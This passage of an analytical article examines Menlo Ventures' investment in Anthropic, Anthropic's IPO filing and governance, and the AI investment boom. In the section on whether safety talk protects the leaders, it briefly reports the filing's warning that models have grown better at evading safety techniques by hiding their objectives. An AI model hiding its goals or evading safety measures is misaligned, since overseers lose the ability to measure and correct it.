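The two explanations also overlap, because some safety work improves the product. For example, a model that reliably follows its instructions is both safer and more useful.

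But customers will pay only for the safety that protects them. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that keeps its data private, but much less reason to pay for a lower chance that a stranger will use the same model to make a biological weapon. The owners of the video recorders hijacked in the Dyn attack were in a similar position, since somebody else suffered the damage. Insurance may not fill the gap either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors a catastrophe caused by AI could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

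### What safety may cost shareholders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes its unusual governance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

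Menlo therefore has little power to make Anthropic put profit first. Murphy was a board observer after the 2024 round but no longer is, and Yasmin Razavi of Spark is the only investor with a seat.

Anthropic told investors that its safety assessments might lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use, any of which could mean lost sales. It also warned that its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "political backlash", possibly including investigations and worse treatment in government contracts, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

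These warnings fit poorly with the idea that safety is always profitable. But they are not strong evidence that Anthropic would sacrifice profit for safety, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

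The commitments leave Anthropic's managers a lot of discretion. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explained that the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway. Outside shareholders who want to enforce the trust's terms in court must hold at least 10 percent of the eligible votes for a year, so Menlo would need many other shareholders to join it.

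In an Associated Press story published by ABC News as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the "real test" would come if public benefit became costly. The Tech Trenches newsletter *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* suggests that Anthropic has already faced that test. The company had a binding safety commitment when it was worth $4 billion, kept it at $183 billion and removed it at $380 billion. The newsletter's writer was careful not to claim that the money caused the change, and the timing alone does not prove that it did. Still, if every safety commitment paid for itself, Anthropic would have had little commercial reason to drop one.

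### Whether safety talk protects the leaders

Some critics think Anthropic's warnings about AI serve its own interests. AI Productivity, a site about AI tools, argues that a pause in development would mostly help whoever is already ahead. Strict rules could have a similar effect if large companies can afford to comply and startups cannot. Ganesan raised this objection to regulation in 2017.

Mowshowitz's reading of the filing gives the critics some support. He concluded that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, which would limit its rivals too. But a company that sincerely feared the technology might take the same position, since slowing down alone could give the lead to someone less careful. The rules Anthropic supports would reveal more about its motives. Tough tests for only the most powerful models would mainly burden Anthropic and its closest competitors,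 whereas an expensive licence for every developer would mainly keep out newcomers.

Menlo has set aside $50 million for new AI research labs, which heavy regulation could hurt. But its Anthropic stake is worth about 400 times as much, so Menlo would probably gain overall if new rules favoured the leading labs.

AI Productivity also argues that a company that truly feared self-improving AI would not race to build it while asking regulators to slow its competitors. Mowshowitz described such self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and noted the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals without it. Claude models already write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors misbehaving models could undermine that work. The company also said that its models had become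 better at evading some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

These warnings will probably not lose Anthropic many customers. A bank choosing a model wants to know whether the model will leak data, but has little reason to care how much of Anthropic's safety research Claude does.

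## The AI investment boom, the bubble question and Chinese competition

On 23 June 2026, five months before Anthropic's shares began trading, Menlo Ventures announced that it had raised $3 billion, the most in its 50 years. By then many investors feared that AI was a bubble, with prices far above what the companies' earnings could justify. The Next Web reported that Ganesan called this "a natural part of any technology cycle". He said Menlo's defence was discipline about fund size and a focus on the best companies it could find.

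The remark about cycles is true but not much comfort, because people who buy at the peak of a bubble often lose their money even though the technology usually survives. Startup prices last boomed in 2021. The Next Web's *AI is crushing startup valuations for companies that raised before ChatGPT existed* cites estimates from the data company PitchBook that startups that have not raised money since that year are now worth 68 percent less on average. That figure probably makes 2021 look worse than it was, because it leaves out companies healthy enough to raise again. Still, a fund that bought heavily that year would have needed some very good companies to make up for the rest.

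### A record sum from a disciplined firm

Menlo split the money between two funds. Menlo Ventures XVII backs companies in their seed and Series A rounds, and Menlo Inflection IV invests from Series B onwards, when a company is already growing fast. When Ganesan and Murphy pitched the funds in September 2025, the targets were $650 million and $850 million, according to Washington State Investment Board minutes. Menlo then raised twice the combined target. In November 2023 it had raised $1.35 billion, according to *Menlo Ventures Raises $3 Billion for AI* (2026), an announcement by its law firm, Cooley.

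Menlo's fundraising was restrained by its rivals' standards. Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $15 billion in early 2026, and Sequoia raised about $7 billion for a single fund. But Menlo doubled its target nine months after pitching it, which does not seem very disciplined. Albourne, the pension board's adviser, had counted Menlo's moderate size among its strengths when the target was still $1.5 billion.

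Size matters because the profits have to grow with the fund. Suppose Menlo owns 10 percent of each company by the time it sells. To double $1.5 billion, it needs companies worth $30 billion between them. To double $3 billion, it needs companies worth $60 billion. The partners also have a reason to raise more than they can invest well. At the 2 percent yearly fee that Ganesan described in 2016, $3 billion would bring the firm $60 million a year whether or not the investments succeed. (Menlo has not published the actual fee.)

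Large multiples are even harder to achieve in later rounds. Menlo put $20 million into Uber in 2011, at a valuation of $322 million. For that investment to grow tenfold, ignoring dilution, Uber had to be worth $3.2 billion. In the year to June 2026, Menlo put $100 million into Lovable, a Swedish coding startup valued at $6.6 billion. For the same tenfold return, Lovable would have to be worth $66 billion.

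There are good reasons to invest late anyway. Fewer of these companies should fail, since they already have customers, and the pension board's minutes describe the growth fund as the lower-risk of the two. Companies also stay private longer, so a firm that stops at Series A misses much of their growth. Even Benchmark, known for early rounds, recently raised its first growth fund after three decades.

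Investors can also earn large returns from expensive rounds. Sequoia passed on Anthropic at lower prices and first invested in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion, according to VCCircle. Nine months later the company was worth almost four times as much, though Anthropic is the most favorable example of this.

### How a fund can profit when most of its companies fail

Concentrating on the best companies makes sense because a few investments earn most of the money in venture capital. Imagine a $100 million fund that puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and loses money on 15 of them, which matches the 75 percent failure rate that Ganesan cited to the Senate in 2017:

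| Companies | Each returns | Invested | Returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Nothing | $50 million | $0 |
| 5 | Half the money | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| 4 | 3 times the money | $20 million | $60 million |
| 1 | 30 times the money | $5 million | $150 million |
| 20 | | $100 million | $222.5 million |

The fund more than doubles its money before fees. At the 64.8 percent loss rate that Ganesan cited for financings, 13 of the 20 investments would lose money instead of 15, which changes the result little. Without its best company, though, the fund would turn $95 million into $72.5 million, a loss of 24 percent.

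Suppose the same partners raise another fund and are just as good at choosing companies. If each of its 20 companies independently has a one-in-20 chance of returning 30 times the money, there is a 36 percent chance that none will. The fund would then probably lose money, even though the partners had done nothing differently.

A success like Anthropic is much rarer than one in 20, so it is even weaker evidence of how a firm's next fund will perform. If one startup in a thousand did that well, and 300 venture firms each picked 20 startups at random, about six of the firms would end up with one by chance. All six could cite it when raising money from pension funds.

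Menlo's reasons for backing Anthropic turned out to be right, but its record over many investments is a better guide to how the new funds may perform. By mid-2025, the Washington board's investments in Menlo since 1980 were worth 1.86 times the money paid in, after fees, according to Menlo Ventures. That includes the two Anthropic vehicles, which had not yet paid out any cash. The three managing partners had invested $2.8 billion in 199 companies over their careers, including at previous firms, and those investments were worth $10.6 billion.

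These results are good, but far below the roughly 20-fold gain on Anthropic. A limited partner in the new funds should expect returns much closer to the long-run figure.

### Whether Menlo can pick the best companies

Ganesan answers the luck objection by saying that "strong portfolios attract strong founders", which would make one success lead to the next. The same words appear in Menlo's announcement, so they are probably best read as the firm's sales pitch.

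This is probably partly true, but a stake in Anthropic doesn't by itself distinguish Menlo from the other investors a founder could choose. Spark, Sequoia, Lightspeed and Iconiq are also shareholders, and Lightspeed and Iconiq each own more of the company than Menlo does.

The Anthology Fund is more distinctive, and its original budget shows how Menlo concentrates its money. Of the first $100 million, Menlo planned to spread $20 million over 35 to 40 very young companies and $40 million over another seven to ten. The remaining $40 million was for two or three companies at Series A or B. This approach is sensible because Menlo does not have to know the winners at the start.

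However, AI is changing so fast that even a careful investment can go bad quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that deals which looked good in 2024 were obsolete by 2026. Kamran Ansari, an investor at Kapital Ventures, thought only businesses with regulated licences or hard-to-get data had some protection, and said "everything else feels exposed".

Menlo's portfolio is also concentrated in AI, which Ganesan does not address in his defence. The worked example treated each company's success or failure as independent, but Menlo says it has gone "ALL IN on AI". If businesses cut their spending on AI, many of Menlo's companies will suffer at once, including some of the best.

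### Deedy Das's warning

Ganesan's colleague Deedy Das had been much blunter six months before the fundraising. "2026 will be a year of reckoning," he said in Business Insider's *2025 was the year of VC FOMO*. He could think of almost 20 companies with billion-dollar valuations and no revenue, and did not think "it takes a genius to know that not all of them can work".

Das was especially worried that many of his friends were raising money at high valuations before formally starting their companies. He asked what it meant for the industry if a founder could raise $50 million before incorporating. A typical seed round is about $2.5 million, but investors made nearly 700 seed investments of $10 million or more in 2025, a record. Naveen Rao, formerly of the software company Databricks, announced $475 million in seed funding for a new startup, Unconventional AI, at a valuation of $4.5 billion,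 the same as Anthropic's in May 2023.

Investors were also checking companies less carefully. Cathy Gao of Sapphire Ventures said investors were getting less information and less time with founders, and had to take a deal or leave it. Meanwhile, venture firms were heading for their worst year of fundraising since 2017. Das said that when large investments coincide with weak fundraising, "there is some correction in the market".

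Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, also called companies with billions in funding and no revenue "clearly a bubble" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *CEO of a $134 billion software giant blasts companies*).

Das and Ganesan mostly agree. Das said that not all of these startups could work, which is consistent with one or two doing extremely well. An investor who bought the same small share of all 20 at a valuation of $1 billion each would still make money, before dilution, if one grew to be worth $30 billion and the rest became worthless. But most investors own only one or two of them.

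Menlo itself invests in companies of the kind Das described. Its $50 million for new research labs includes an investment in Flapping Airplanes, which was valued at $1.5 billion at its inception. The $50 million is less than 2 percent of what Menlo raised in June, so the firm could absorb the loss if these investments failed. A rule against backing startups without revenue would have kept Menlo from investing in Anthropic in 2023.

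The AI investment boom had not ended by the spring of 2026. AI startups raised $255.5 billion worldwide in the first quarter, more than in all of 2025. PitchBook estimated that more than 220 companies had lost their billion-dollar valuations, but the best-known of them were older consumer brands and software firms, not new AI labs.

Das gave Garfinkle (2026) a more careful forecast in *Crystal Ball*. He expected many AI valuations to fall and the best companies to keep succeeding, though perhaps less than they had hoped. This was too cautious about Anthropic, at least.

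### High prices and strong demand

A startup can be overpriced even when demand for AI is strong. The $1 billion valuation of a company with no revenue depends on what investors think it might sell one day. Current spending by customers is evidence of demand for AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose about 81-fold between the start of 2025 and October 2026.

Anthropic's valuation fell relative to its revenue. In March 2025 investors valued the company at $61.5 billion, about 60 times its annualised revenue at the start of that year. Its $1.5 trillion valuation at listing was about 19 times its October revenue.

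That does not make Anthropic cheap. If it kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, for example, the listing price would be about 74 times yearly profit at October's level of sales. Shareholders are counting on a lot more growth, and they could lose money if demand grows more slowly than they expect, even if it stays strong.

Anthropic's revenue also doesn't prove that its customers are getting their money's worth. Ganesan raised this point himself in Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026). He said that businesses would need to see a real return on their spending, and that countries would need meaningfully faster productivity growth to keep the investment going. A company may pay for AI for a year or two because its competitors do, and then cut back if it doesn't save money.

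He also made three predictions for 2026: some of the aggressive spending could bankrupt major companies, a major AI company would go public, and US economic growth would rise by more than one percentage point. The second came true when Anthropic listed. The growth forecast can't be checked until the full year's figures come out in 2027, and the bankruptcy warning is hard to score because he said only that bankruptcies could happen. The warning was still more useful than his June remark about technology cycles, because he described how AI could succeed while its investors lost money.

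Ganesan has made no known public comment on Chinese AI, including DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap model alarmed investors in January 2025.
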